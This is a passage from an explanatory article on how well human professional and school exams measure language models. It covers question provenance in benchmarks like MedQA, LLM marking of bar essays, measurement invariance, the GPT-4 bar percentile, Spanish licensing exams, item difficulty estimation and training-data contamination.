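A pass on KMMLU-Pro is also easier to get than a real licence in some respects. Many of these professions have a second or third exam with written answers, which the benchmark leaves out. The lawyers' exam has no fixed pass mark because it admits a certain top proportion of candidates each year, so Hong and colleagues used a typical cut-off of about 54%. For judicial scriveners, whose work resembles that of a paralegal or notary, they followed the official rule of 40% in each subject with no minimum average. Even so, no model passed. The results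 are now dated, as developers have since replaced all the models in the table.

### How real the "real exam questions" are

Most of the questions in KMMLU-Pro can be traced to an official exam paper. That is not true of many other benchmarks, and their descriptions tend to become more impressive as other researchers repeat them.

Jin and colleagues write in their abstract that MedQA's questions come from professional medical board exams in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. Later in the paper, they explain that they used both real exams and mock tests, all free to read online. Two years later, *Can large language models reason about medical questions?* (2022) described the American part as "historical questions" from the USMLE and did not mention mock tests.

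Alwakeel, Nagori and colleagues (2025) give a very different account in *Evaluating LLMs in Medicine*. They say that only 300 of the 12,723 American questions came from the exam body, and that these came from its tutorial material. The other 98% came from commercial websites that do not explain who wrote the questions or how they were checked. Alwakeel and colleagues, who work at a university hospital, also say that one of the examples in the original MedQA paper has a medically wrong answer.

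Even researchers who look into where a benchmark's questions come from can get it wrong. Luo and colleagues compared the sources of six medical benchmarks and found that only two, their own and MedMCQA, had a source that others could verify. They listed MedQA's source as textbooks, but Jin and colleagues had collected the textbooks for programs to look things up in, and the questions came from elsewhere. Alwakeel and colleagues doubt whether MedMCQA's questions are genuine exam questions and ask how the public could have obtained them. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) describes them as a mixture of mock exams and published past papers, which seems the safest description.

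CPsyExam has about 22,000 questions from four Chinese exam systems: the graduate entrance exam, the exam for psychological counsellors, the teachers' qualification exam and the exams for adults who study on their own. Zhao and colleagues copied some questions from four websites and scanned others from books. They acknowledge that many of the website questions came from mock exams, but consider this an advantage because mock exams circulate less widely than official papers and models are less likely to have seen them. Huang and colleagues used mock exams in C-Eval for the same reason.

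The argument has some force, but it means giving up much of what makes an exam question credible. A skilled writer of mock exams can follow the official syllabus, but the questions have usually not been tried on real candidates, nobody has set a pass mark for them, and no candidate has had a reason to challenge the answer key. A score on such questions can still show that one model knows more psychology than another, but not that a model would have passed the counsellors' exam. Zhao and colleagues also took equal numbers of questions from the four systems, so they set the test's balance of topics themselves rather than taking it from an exam.

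EMPEC shows that researchers can document their questions better when the government publishes past papers, as Taiwan does. Each of its 157,803 questions has a record of its year and source, so anyone who doubts an answer key can look up the original. Researchers can also select the questions from one year or check whether an old question still reflects current practice.

### Copyright and secret question banks

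Researchers use mock exams partly because the best-tested questions are often unavailable. NBME reuses the questions in its bank and could no longer do so if it published them, because candidates would learn the answers. Exam bodies that publish their papers, as in Korea and Taiwan, need a steady supply of new questions and risk a leak whenever they try one out on candidates beforehand. A researcher may therefore have to choose between a question with a public source and one with good statistics.

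Some exam bodies sell practice material. For *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems*, the researchers bought 2,173 self-assessment questions from NBME, covering all three Steps of the exam. These are much closer to the real exam than questions from an unknown website. However, buyers do not get the right to publish the questions, so other researchers who want to check the result have to buy them too.

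Copyright also affects what a benchmark contains. The *KMMLU* team replaced 147 test questions during their review for copyrighted material. Jin and colleagues altered MedQA's American and mainland Chinese questions to comply with fair use, the American legal rule that allows some use of copyrighted work without permission. They shuffled each question's options and deleted one wrong option at random, leaving four.

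The deletion makes the questions easier. Blind guessing succeeds 25% of the time instead of 20%, and people who half know the subject gain even more. Suppose a candidate has narrowed five options down to the key and one tempting distractor, and would guess between them at random. The deletion has a one in four chance of removing the tempting distractor, in which case the candidate is sure to be right. The chance of success rises from 50% to 3/4 × 50% + 1/4 × 100% = 62.5%. Any facility figure from the original question would be out of date.

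Licences can also make corrections harder. Hong and colleagues released their benchmarks under terms that forbid commercial use and altered versions. Another team that found an error in the answer key could report it but would need permission to publish a corrected copy.

Alwakeel and colleagues propose that a dedicated organisation should keep medical questions secret and test models on its own premises. Exam bodies might then be willing to lend their best questions. But companies usually run their most capable models on their own computers, so the organisation would have to send every question to the company being tested, unless the company agreed to hand over the model. Outsiders would also be unable to look for faults like those in KMMLU, and would have to trust the organisation to find them.

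### When the answer is an essay

So far the marking has been mechanical, but many professional exams also require written answers, which somebody has to judge. Thailand's bar exam consists entirely of essays. Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) used it in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* to test how well models write and mark legal answers.

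Three examiners from the Thai Bar Council wrote three new questions on business law for a mock exam, each worth ten marks. A real session has ten questions. Forty-two people who were preparing for the bar exam wrote their answers by hand in three hours. Eight models answered the same questions, and the researchers copied their answers into the same kind of booklet. They then shuffled all the booklets together and did not tell the examiners that any of the candidates were machines.

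The people averaged 12.0 marks out of 30 and the models 13.1. The best person scored 21, one mark more than Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The pass mark was 15, and 36% of the people (15 of 42) passed. The paper says that two of the eight models passed, but its table shows that a third, GPT-5.4 Pro, also passed with 16. Three essays are too few to say much about any one model. Only one examiner marked each question, so the scores also depend on how strict that examiner was.

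The researchers tested this by having all three examiners mark the same 15 answers, from five candidates. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when markers agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. The examiners' alpha was only 0.36 overall, though they agreed well on two of the questions, with an alpha of 0.75. Nearly all the disagreement was on the remaining question, where three candidates had reached the right conclusion without citing the section of the law that decided the case. The table shows the marks that the examiners and three models gave these three answers. The models had the same official marking rules and model answer as the examiners.

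| Answer | Examiner A | Examiner B | Examiner C | Claude 4.6 Opus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 7 | 8 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| Second | 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5.5 | 7 |
| Third | 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |

The marking rules give a right conclusion 0 or 1 if the reasoning is unusable and 7 or 8 if it is good. They do not specify which applies when the deciding section is missing. Examiner A thought the omission made the reasoning unusable, but the other two did not. The pass mark is 15 out of 30, so that difference of six or seven marks could easily decide whether someone passes.

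The three models agreed with one another much better than the examiners did, with an alpha of 0.77, but this does not show that they were better markers. When Akarajaradwong and colleagues extended the test to 26 models, 22 gave these three answers marks close to those of examiners B and C. Only one came near examiner A's marks, and not on all three answers. If A's reading of the rules is legitimate, as the researchers believe, the models agree because they all miss it. Researchers often choose a model as a marker because it agrees best with a panel of people, which tends to favour the majority view where the panel is split. The figures are rough because there were only 15 answers. The 95% interval for the examiners' alpha runs from −0.09 to 0.71.

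Some models were poor markers for simpler reasons. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave each of the 15 answers a mark of either 3.5 or 7.5. GPT-5.4 Mini gave high marks to answers with the right conclusion, even when it had described their reasoning as wrong in its own comments.

Markers have less to decide in Brazil's bar exam. In its second part, candidates write one legal document worth 5 points and answer four questions worth 1.25 points each, and they need 6 points out of 10 to pass. The exam board publishes a model answer and a table of marks. For one question about a convicted man who has died, the first half of the answer is worth 0.65 points: 0.20 for the principle that punishment cannot pass to another person, 0.35 for saying that his death ends it, and 0.10 for citing the right article of law. An answer without the citation loses 0.10 points, while in Thailand it could lose most of the marks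 for the question.

Pires, Malaquias Junior and Nogueira (2025), in *Automatic Legal Writing Evaluation of LLMs*, turned 105 of these tasks into a benchmark. The tasks make up 21 complete exams, from three sittings in each of seven areas of law. OpenAI's o1 marked the responses using the board's model answers and tables, at a cost of $50 to $55 per model tested. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 7.93 and passed all 21 exams. GPT-4o passed 18, the Brazilian model Sabiá-3 passed 16 and Qwen2.5-72B passed 5. Unlike the human candidates, the models had no line limit.

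Whether these passes are real depends on o1's marking. Pires and colleagues compared it with human examiners' marking on three scripts, which successful candidates had posted on a preparatory course's website.

| Exam | Human examiners | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal law | 10.00 | 9.80 |
| Civil law | 6.10 | 7.50 |
| Labour law | 8.15 | 8.15 |

The paper calls this a strong correlation, but three scripts are too few to establish one. The labour law scores match perfectly partly by luck, since o1 gave 0.6 points too few on one question and 0.6 too many on the rest of the exam. The civil law script is the most worrying, because it was the only one close to the pass mark and o1 gave it 1.4 points too many. If o1 made the same error on every exam, correcting it would reduce Claude 3.5 Sonnet's passes from 21 to 16 and leave Qwen2.5-72B with none.

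Pires and colleagues acknowledge that they had no failed scripts to test. Failed scripts matter most because the harm from a marker that gives too many marks is that it passes people who should fail. Candidates who fail have little reason to post their answers online, so researchers would probably have to get them from the exam board.

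## Whether human difficulty and pass marks apply to models

Candidates' answers determine a question's facility (how easy it is), a panel sets the cut score by imagining a borderline candidate, and a percentile ranks one candidate against the others. Researchers who write that a model passed an exam, or came in the top 10%, are therefore applying measures based only on people to a model.

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, consider it a mistake to evaluate models with human tests. They compare it to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where a reading of 0 would not mean that the robot is dead.

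Part of their objection concerns the population tested. An exam body measures how difficult its questions are for a particular group of people, which does not include language models. The SAT, an American college entrance test for older teenagers, would be unsuitable for young children for the same reason. The other part concerns the construct, the ability that the exam is meant to measure. Ideas such as legal or clinical competence come from observing people. A person who knows the drugs can usually also reason about a patient, because the same training teaches both, but a model could have one ability without the other.

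Suppose an exam has 100 questions about facts and 100 about patients, each with four options, and a pass mark of 60%. Human candidates who just pass get about 60 right in each half. A model that gets 95 of the fact questions and 25 of the patient questions right also scores 60%, even though it does no better than guessing on the patient questions. The panel did not have a candidate like this in mind when it set the pass mark.

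The problem shrinks as scores rise. A model that answers 190 of 200 questions correctly cannot have failed either half of the exam, though it could still have missed every question on a small topic. At that level, the mismatch matters mainly for conclusions that go beyond the questions on the exam.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor questioned those conclusions soon after GPT-4 appeared, in AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* (2023). They argued that a model has read so much text that few exam questions are very different from something it has already seen. It can therefore answer them with shallower reasoning than a person needs, and may lack the reasoning that people who pass go on to use at work. They added that professional exams reward subject knowledge, which is what language models are best at, more than practical skill. Narayanan and Kapoor gave reasons for doubt but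 did not compare how people and GPT-4 solve the same bar questions.

### Testing whether a score means the same thing

Psychologists have a name for the property that would justify using a human scale for models: measurement invariance. It holds if the chance of any set of answers depends only on ability and not on which group the test-taker belongs to. Sühr and colleagues give the standard definition:

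F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

Here X is the set of answers, ξ is the ability, y is a particular level of it, g is the group, and F is the probability distribution of the answers. Researchers often test for invariance by fitting a simple equation to each group separately:

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

Xᵢ is the score on question i, αᵢ is a starting level, εᵢ is noise, and λᵢ, called the loading, is how much the score rises with ability. For example, a right answer to a question about a rare drug interaction might be a sign of long and careful study among medical students, so the loading would be high. Among models that have all read the drug's leaflet, a right answer might be very weak evidence of ability. If the loadings differ like this, equal totals do not show that a student and a model have equal ability.

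The only test for which the paper shows a failure of invariance is a personality questionnaire. Such questionnaires word some questions in reverse, so a model that gives the same answer to everything can look like an average person. On an exam, the same habit would earn no more marks than guessing. The personality results are therefore weak evidence about exams, and researchers have to look at exam answers to find out whether invariance holds there.

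### The bar exam percentile

Even people who accept the human scale have to decide which humans to compare a model with. OpenAI's claim that GPT-4 reached about the 90th percentile on the bar exam depended on this choice. *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive* (Alexander, 2024) reports a recalculation by Eric Martinez, then a doctoral student at MIT. He found that the 90th percentile came from a comparison with people who sat the exam in February, most of whom had failed in July. People who repeat the exam tend to get lower scores. Among first-time candidates, GPT-4 was at about the 60th percentile, and on the essays alone, about the 40th.

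Invented numbers show how large the effect can be. Suppose 1,000 people sit the exam in February, 800 of whom have taken it before, and GPT-4 outscores 780 of these repeaters and 120 of the 200 newcomers. Its score would be at the 90th percentile overall (900 of 1,000) but only the 60th among newcomers (120 of 200).

Martinez thought the fairest comparison was with first-time candidates or, if the aim was to compare GPT-4 with lawyers, with people who passed. He also noticed that the reported jump from the 10th percentile for GPT-3.5 to the 90th for GPT-4 was about twice the jump on the law school admission test.

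His other objection applies to any pass-or-fail exam. Bar candidates gain nothing from scoring far above the pass mark, so a high percentile partly shows that other candidates had no reason to keep studying. Similarly, someone who has to run a mile in seven minutes to join the army may not train to run it any faster.

Spain's specialist exams do not have this problem. In the January 2025 medical exam, 13,711 people competed for 9,007 posts. *GPT-4o and OpenAI o1 Performance* reports that the exam score made up 90% of the grade that ranked them. Almost every candidate therefore had a reason to try for every mark.

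### Spain's exams of January 2026

The Spanish exams also allow a much more detailed comparison, because figures exist for how many candidates chose each option. *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models* (García-Hidalgo, Carpio-Salmerón and colleagues, 2026) used these figures to test whether people and models struggle with the same questions. It covered the January 2026 exams in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy, for which the ministry had admitted 34,553 candidates. It kept 839 of the 889 questions, leaving out those that were annulled or had no valid key.

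They tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at three levels of effort. They gave each version both a neutral prompt and an expert one, for 12 configurations in all. The best configuration, GPT-5.2 at high effort with the neutral prompt, answered 795 questions correctly, or 94.8%. The weakest, Claude Haiku 4.5 with the neutral prompt, got 85.2%. On the medical exam, the best configuration missed one of 203 questions. In *Evaluating the Efficacy of ChatGPT*, GPT-4 had scored 86.8% on the 2022 medical exam, excluding the questions that needed pictures.

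Eleven questions had no usable figures for candidates or lacked an answer from one configuration, which left 828 for the comparison. The best configuration got 794 of those 828 right (95.9%), but only one of the other 11. Most of the 11 were probably faulty, at least as the models received them.

For each question, the researchers calculated the share of people who answered correctly, leaving out those who gave no answer (human facility), and the share of the 12 configurations that answered correctly (machine facility).

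| Exam | Questions | Average human facility | Average machine facility | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 203 | 67.7% | 95.9% | 0.30 |
| Nursing | 210 | 61.7% | 92.9% | 0.38 |
| Psychology | 209 | 55.2% | 89.8% | 0.49 |
| Pharmacy | 206 | 65.6% | 94.6% | 0.38 |
| All four | 828 | 62.5% | 93.2% | 0.40 |

A correlation of 0.40 means the two orders of difficulty are loosely related. Average machine facility was 72% on the tenth of the questions that people found hardest and 100% on the tenth they found easiest. But on 147 questions, fewer than half of the people answered correctly while every configuration did.

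The correlation was lowest in medicine, where the models were closest to perfect, and highest in psychology, where they were furthest from it. This suggests that the correlation was low because the models got so many questions right. All 12 configurations got 668 of the 828 questions right, so their results can't rank those 668 by difficulty. So many ties would lower the correlation even if people and models found exactly the same things hard.

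García-Hidalgo and colleagues used a simulation to estimate by how much. They assumed that every question had a single difficulty, which they worked out from the human results, and that models differed from people only in being better by the same amount on every question. They chose that amount to match the models' actual average facility. Suppose, for example, that the advantage is three units on the scale used in item response theory. A model would then have a 95% chance of getting a question right if half of the people do, and an 83% chance if only a fifth do. Twelve models answering independently would all get the first question right 56% of the time, but the second only 11% of the time. Under this assumption, there should be few questions that most people get wrong and every model gets right.

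In 2,000 runs of the simulation, the correlation averaged 0.63 and never fell as low as 0.40. The simulation also predicted about 51 questions that most people missed and no configuration missed, but the real exams had 147. The result held when the researchers changed the size of the advantage and allowed for guessing. Ties alone therefore do not explain the weak correlation, at least if the models' advantage is the same on every question.

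The difference between 51 and 147 has other possible explanations. Six of the 12 configurations use the same model, and closely related configurations tend to get the same questions right and wrong. This increases the number of questions that all of them get right, so the choice of models may account for part of the difference. For nursing and pharmacy, the models also answered 24 of the 828 questions without the pictures that candidates saw. They got 71% of these right, compared with 95% of the other questions on those exams. A missing picture makes a question hard for a reason unrelated to the subject being tested. Each configuration also answered each question only once.

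The models resembled people more in their wrong answers than in their right ones. Across 672 wrong answers, they chose the wrong option that was most popular with people 64% of the time. Picking at random among the three wrong options would have given 33%, and picking each wrong option as often as people who got the question wrong did would have given 65%. The researchers added the 65% comparison after their main analysis, and the 672 answers are not independent, because several often came from the same question.

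On Spain's exams, all 12 configurations got the same 668 questions right and the same 10 wrong, so only the remaining 150 questions, 18% of the total, separate them. Eight of the 12 scored between 93.4% and 94.8%, with a margin of error of about one and a half points each, so the exams cannot reliably rank those eight. Some of the 10 questions that every configuration got wrong may have incorrect answers in the key. On the psychology exam, the teachers whom the researchers used as a reference agreed with the official answers only 88% of the time.

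Choosing the questions that people find hardest, as *KMMLU* did, would help a little, because models scored well below 100% on the hardest tenth. But it would also bring in many questions that are hard only for people.

### Comparisons on school exams

Ties are less of a problem if researchers look at how sure a model is, because two models can choose the right option with different probabilities, such as 99% and 60%. Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025), in *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, recorded these probabilities for 18 models that anyone can download. Their 1,053 questions came from American school tests in reading, history and economics and from Cambridge reading tests for learners of English. They asked each question four times, so that every option appeared once in every position, and averaged the results.

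Large models concentrated their probability on one answer far more than people agreed on one, so the researchers lowered each model's confidence until its probabilities matched people's answers as closely as possible. They fitted this adjustment on the test questions themselves, which gave the models the best chance of matching people. If the same questions were hard for a model and for people, the model should have given the right answer a lower probability on questions that fewer people answered correctly.

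Models were usually less sure of the right answer when students found a question harder, but the link was not strong. The highest correlations, from 0.32 to 0.56 depending on the model, were for intermediate English reading. Most of the others were weaker. On some history questions for fourth-graders (aged nine or ten), some models were surer of the right answer when the children found the question harder. Reading questions come with a text that contains the information needed, while history questions depend on memory, so the two subjects may differ because models and children remember different things. The history and economics questions also had more pictures, which the models received only as written descriptions.

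The probabilities these models gave to wrong options were a poor match for people's choices. This can be consistent with the Spanish result, because the Spanish figure covers only the answers that models got wrong. Säuberli and colleagues looked at every question, including those where a model gave almost no probability to a distractor that many pupils chose.

In *Examining the Behavior of LLM Architectures*, Locatelli, Miranda and colleagues (2024) tested whether models resemble a particular kind of candidate. They divided the students who took Brazil's university entrance exam, the ENEM, in 2022 into eight groups by social and economic background, and compared their answers with those of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and MariTalk, a Brazilian model. None of the groups answered as the models did. The models seemed closest to the better-off students, but mainly because those students got more questions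 right.

### Predicting what people will find hard

Finding a question hard is different from predicting that others will. A mathematics teacher can answer every question about fractions and still predict which ones a class of 12-year-olds will get wrong. Similarly, a model might judge difficulty well even if it scores 100%, or badly even if it struggles with the same questions as people. This matters to exam bodies, which could save a lot of money if a model could replace some of their trials on candidates.

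In *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs*, Brant, Kühn and Pang (2026) asked ten models, including GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 4 Sonnet, to rate the difficulty of 1,031 questions from Brazil's ENEM exam on a scale from 1 to 10, using up to eight kinds of prompt. Brazil publishes the difficulty of each question, estimated from students' answers, and the researchers converted these estimates to the same scale.

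The models systematically rated the questions as too easy. Ratings from OpenAI's o3 were typically two or three points too low. The most accurate model, with the prompt that suited it best, had a typical error of 1.40 points, while giving every question the average difficulty would have produced a typical error of 1.19. Adding a couple of points to every rating can correct a constant error, but it does not improve the order of the questions. The best rank correlation with the true difficulties was 0.37, and two of the ten models had correlations of only about 0.1.

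That 0.37 isn't directly comparable with the 0.40 from Spain, because the Spanish figure compares models' own results with people's, while the Brazilian one compares people's results with models' opinions about them. The Brazilian test was also somewhat unfair to the models, because Brant and colleagues translated the questions into English and replaced the pictures in 38% of them with descriptions. In mathematics, students found the questions with pictures easier than the others, but the models did not predict this.

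Another approach is to have a model play many candidates and calculate the difficulty of questions from their answers. Without further guidance, these imaginary candidates are too good and too alike. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) shows both faults on a scale of computer skills calibrated on people. The average model respondent was 2.4 units above the average person, and the model respondents' results were about 60% as spread out as people's. About 14% of the people, but none of the model respondents, gave the lowest possible answer to every question.

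Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration*, got much better results by telling the model exactly which skills each imaginary pupil had and lacked. They used a 15-problem fractions test that 536 American pupils had taken. The test involves five skills, such as simplifying a fraction or borrowing from a whole number, which gives 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations. For each imaginary pupil, the model received a plain-language description of one combination and answered the test accordingly.

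The best results came from Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash. The rank correlation with the true difficulties was 0.24 without these descriptions, 0.86 with random combinations of skills, and 0.90 when the combinations were as common as among the real pupils. The typical error fell from 6.3 units to 1.3 and then to 0.9.

This result is impressive, but it comes from a small test of a narrow topic, and experts had already worked out which skills each problem needed. A medical exam would involve hundreds of skills, and nobody has a comparable list for one. The last improvement also depended on the answers of the same 536 pupils, and an exam body would not have such answers for a new test. Earlier results that Zhou and colleagues review are mixed. In one experiment, GPT-3.5 put a set of questions in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.87, but in another, GPT-4 was worse than GPT-3.5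 at imitating weaker students. A more capable model can be worse at this because it is less able to make convincing mistakes.

### A scale made from models' own answers

Researchers who only want to know which model is better can argue that they don't need the human scale. Sühr and colleagues largely agree, citing work on image recognition in which rebuilding two well-known tests changed the models' accuracy but not their order. Comparing KMMLU with its cleaned version gave a similar result. But they add that such rankings are stable only among models trained on the same data, and competing companies use different data. A ranking also depends on the mix of questions. MMLU has 1,763 questions about law and 303 about chemistry, so a model that improves at law can overtake one that is much better at chemistry.

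Researchers can also discard the human facility values and re-estimate each question's difficulty and discrimination from models' answers. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) describes one way, using the two-parameter item response model. The method starts with rough estimates of each model's ability and each question's difficulty and discrimination. It adjusts the abilities to fit the answers as well as possible while keeping the question estimates fixed. Then it keeps the abilities fixed and adjusts the question estimates. It repeats these two steps until the estimates stop changing.

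The resulting scale has no natural zero. The chance of a right answer depends on the difference between ability and difficulty, θ − b, so adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty leaves that chance the same. Researchers have to choose a zero, such as the models' average ability. They therefore can't place a human pass mark on the new scale unless they include people's answers in the same calculation.

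Difficulties estimated from models' answers suit models better than those estimated from people's, but they are often imprecise because few models are available. Suppose half of all models would get a question right. With only 12 independent models, the estimate of that share would have a 95% margin of error of 28 percentage points, compared with about 3 for a trial on 1,000 people. Asking the same 12 models the question a hundred times each would measure those models more precisely, but it would not reduce the error that comes from sampling so few.

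The probability a model gives to the right option is more informative than whether its answer was right, so Takayama and Shimizu use it when it is available. In their simulations, adding models with probabilities improved the estimates for the questions more efficiently than adding models with only right or wrong answers. The method helps least with the strongest models, because many companies do not release these probabilities and models that reason before they answer often have no simple probability to use.

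Similarity between models is harder to deal with. If any two respondents' results on a question have a correlation of r, then N of them provide about as much information about its facility as

N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

independent respondents. With r = 0.2, a value chosen only for illustration, 12 models are worth fewer than four. A public leaderboard that Sühr and colleagues mention listed about 4,500 models, many of them adapted from a few originals. With the same r, all 4,500 would be worth about five. However many models one adds, the total never exceeds 1/r. Real correlations vary from pair to pair, but Säuberli and colleagues found that models resembled one another far more than they resembled people, so r is unlikely to be close to zero.

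It is also unclear which models should be sampled. An exam body can define its candidates, such as this year's medical graduates, and take a sample of them. Nobody has a comparable definition of "all language models", and any sample soon goes out of date. If every model in the sample gets a question right, the method cannot estimate its difficulty, because a lower value always fits the answers slightly better. In the Spanish exams, that would rule out 668 of the 828 questions. The 10 questions that every configuration got wrong would also be ruled out, because a higher value always fits better.

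The 150 remaining questions would mostly reflect which models took part. Ten of the 12 configurations scored above 91%, and the other two, both Claude Haiku 4.5, scored 85% to 86%. A question with high discrimination in this group may simply be one that Haiku got wrong.

Putting people and models on one scale would at least show how far their results are comparable. This requires each candidate's answers, and García-Hidalgo and colleagues had only the totals for each question. But Brazil publishes the anonymised answers of everyone who takes the ENEM, so researchers could already run the invariance test that Sühr and colleagues call for on a real exam, if they could find enough models that differ from one another.

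## Memorised questions and answers guessed from wording

A model can choose the right answer to an exam question without having the ability the examiner wanted to test. For example, the question about the eye from Spain's 2013 biology exam is on a public website with its answer key, so a model may have read both during training and may simply repeat the answer. It may instead have read a reworded version of the question from another exam. Or the wording of the options may reveal that the answer is the iris, even to a reader who knows nothing about eyes.

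Human candidates also study past papers and look for clues in the wording. But *Context Matching is not Reasoning* (Wen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) treats memorised answers as a concern only for models, because there are far too many questions for a person to memorise.

### Searching the training data

The most direct way to find out whether a model has seen a question is to look for it in the training data. Developers usually do this by searching for matching text. For GPT-4, OpenAI removed all spaces and symbols, picked three random stretches of 50 characters from each question, and counted the question as contaminated if any of them appeared in the training data. The developers of *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open-source models, searched their data for runs of eight tokens (words or pieces of words) from 208 benchmarks. The highest match rate in any part of the data was only 0.026% of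 documents.

Text matching finds only copies that keep the original wording, so a low figure like this does not rule out reworded copies. Fifty characters without spaces is about ten words, so the search misses a copy if someone has changed a word or two in every line. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, give the example of a school problem about a woman who sells duck eggs. In the original, her ducks "lay 16 eggs per day" and she eats three for breakfast, while in the reworded version they "produce 16 eggs each day" and she consumes three for her morning meal. The arithmetic is the same, but the two versions never share more than four words in a row, so a search for eight matching tokens would probably miss the copy.

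Yang and colleagues used a language model to reword MMLU's test questions and answer options, then trained Meta's Llama 2 13B on the reworded set for 16 passes. Its score on the original questions rose from 54.8% to 85.9%, about the same as GPT-4's. This is an extreme case that no honest developer would create on purpose, but a training set collected from the web can include reworded questions by accident.

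In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched Olmo 3's published training data for accidental copies of test problems. They searched by meaning, using a program that turned each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts about similar things. Google's Gemini then judged whether the closest matches were near copies, defined as texts from which a model could learn all it needed to solve the test problem. They found at least one near copy for 76% of the problems in a test set from Codeforces, a website for programming contests, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic programming exercises. A search like OpenAI's would have removed only 6.5% of the near copies for Codeforces and 0.3% for MBPP.

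Spiesberger and colleagues call their figures lower bounds, but false matches could make them too high. They checked up to 100 possible matches per problem in each of five data sets. If Gemini wrongly accepted 1% of the texts that were not copies, 100 checks would produce at least one false match for 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%, of the problems. In a trial against human judgement, its error rate on such texts was as high as 5.5%. A second check by a stronger model will have removed some of these errors. The evidence that text matching misses copies is harder to dispute, and even exact copies can be missed. At least 49.5% of the test questions in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, appeared word for word in one of Olmo 3's training sets. The developers have since corrected this.

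It is difficult to say what counts as a near copy of an exam question. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) lists paraphrases, fragments of solutions and online discussions among the material that remains after exact copies are removed, and proposes asking whether a model has been exposed to anything close enough to point it to the answer. By that standard, an anatomy textbook contaminates an anatomy exam. A model can answer the Spanish question from a single sentence saying that the iris contains the pigment of the eye, but students also prepare by learning such sentences. The standard works better for questions that require several steps of reasoning, because reading a solution is different from being able to work it out.

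### Before and after the cutoff

Most companies do not let outsiders search their training data, but outsiders can compare a model's results on questions published before and after its cutoff, the date at which its training data end. In the best-known early example, Horace He, a programmer, gave easy Codeforces problems to GPT-4, whose cutoff was September 2021. GPT-4 solved all ten from before 2021 and none of the ten recent ones. If the date made no difference, the chance that the ten solved problems would all be the older ones would be 1 in 184,756.

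In AI Snake Oil, Narayanan and Kapoor reported testing GPT-4 on Codeforces problems from different weeks of 2021. It regularly solved easy problems from before 5 September but none from after 12 September. When they gave it only a problem's title, it produced a link to the contest the problem came from, although it had no internet access. OpenAI's Codeforces result was low because the company had used recent problems. Narayanan and Kapoor could not repeat their check on the exams in OpenAI's report because they knew of no clean way to sort those questions by date.

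Benchmarks that record the year of every question, as EMPEC does for Taiwan's exams, make it easy to separate questions from before and after a model's cutoff. But a newer exam paper may also be harder. Suppose a model scores 95% on a paper from before its cutoff and 88% on a later one, while the average candidate scores 65% and 58%. The candidates' scores also fell by seven points, so the model's drop is not a sign that it memorised questions. If the candidates had scored 65% on both papers, the drop would suggest memorisation. Even then, the inference would be uncertain, because questions that are equally hard for people may not be equally hard for models. GPT-4's fall from ten to zero was too large for this to matter, but most differences between exam years will be much smaller.

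### Altering the questions

A third method, which needs no dates, is to change details of a question that do not affect how to answer it. A model that understands the question should still answer correctly. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell did this with a question from a business school test, and ChatGPT, running on GPT-3.5, answered the changed version incorrectly. According to a reader's comment on AI Snake Oil, GPT-4 answered the same prompt correctly every time in a brief trial.

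Wen and colleagues made such alterations systematically. They took questions from four medical benchmarks (five in a later version of the study), including MedQA and MMLU's professional medicine section, and tested eight models, including OpenAI's o1 and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They tested the five larger models on 100 questions that all five had already answered correctly, and the three smaller models on questions that all eight had already answered correctly. Each model answered every question five times, and they counted its most frequent answer.

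To check for memorised answers, Wen and colleagues shuffled the options, then added more from other questions to make a list of 26. The larger models mostly gave the same answers as before. The smaller models changed theirs much more often, and the researchers conclude that these models had memorised the answers without applying any knowledge.

Luck could explain part of this result. Suppose a small model knows the answers to 40 of 100 questions and guesses the other 60, each with four options. It gets about 15 of the guesses right and scores 55%, which is roughly what Llama 3.1 8B scored on MedQA. If researchers shuffle the options of those 55 questions and the model guesses again where it has to, it will get about 44 right, losing a fifth of its correct answers without having memorised any. Choosing questions that eight models all got right reduces this effect, since those questions are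 probably easy, but does not remove it.

Wen and colleagues also turned each question into a statement that the model had to call true or false. The small models were much more consistent on these than after the shuffle. The researchers take this as a sign that the models had the knowledge but failed to use it on the multiple-choice version. But blind guessing succeeds half the time on true-or-false questions, so some of the higher consistency is to be expected.

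The last alteration was hardest for every model. The researchers either replaced the correct option with "None of the above", or deleted it and told the model to reply "None of the above" if no option was right. All the models gave many wrong answers to questions they had previously got right. When the correct option was deleted, most models were right less than 40% of the time.

#### "None of the others"

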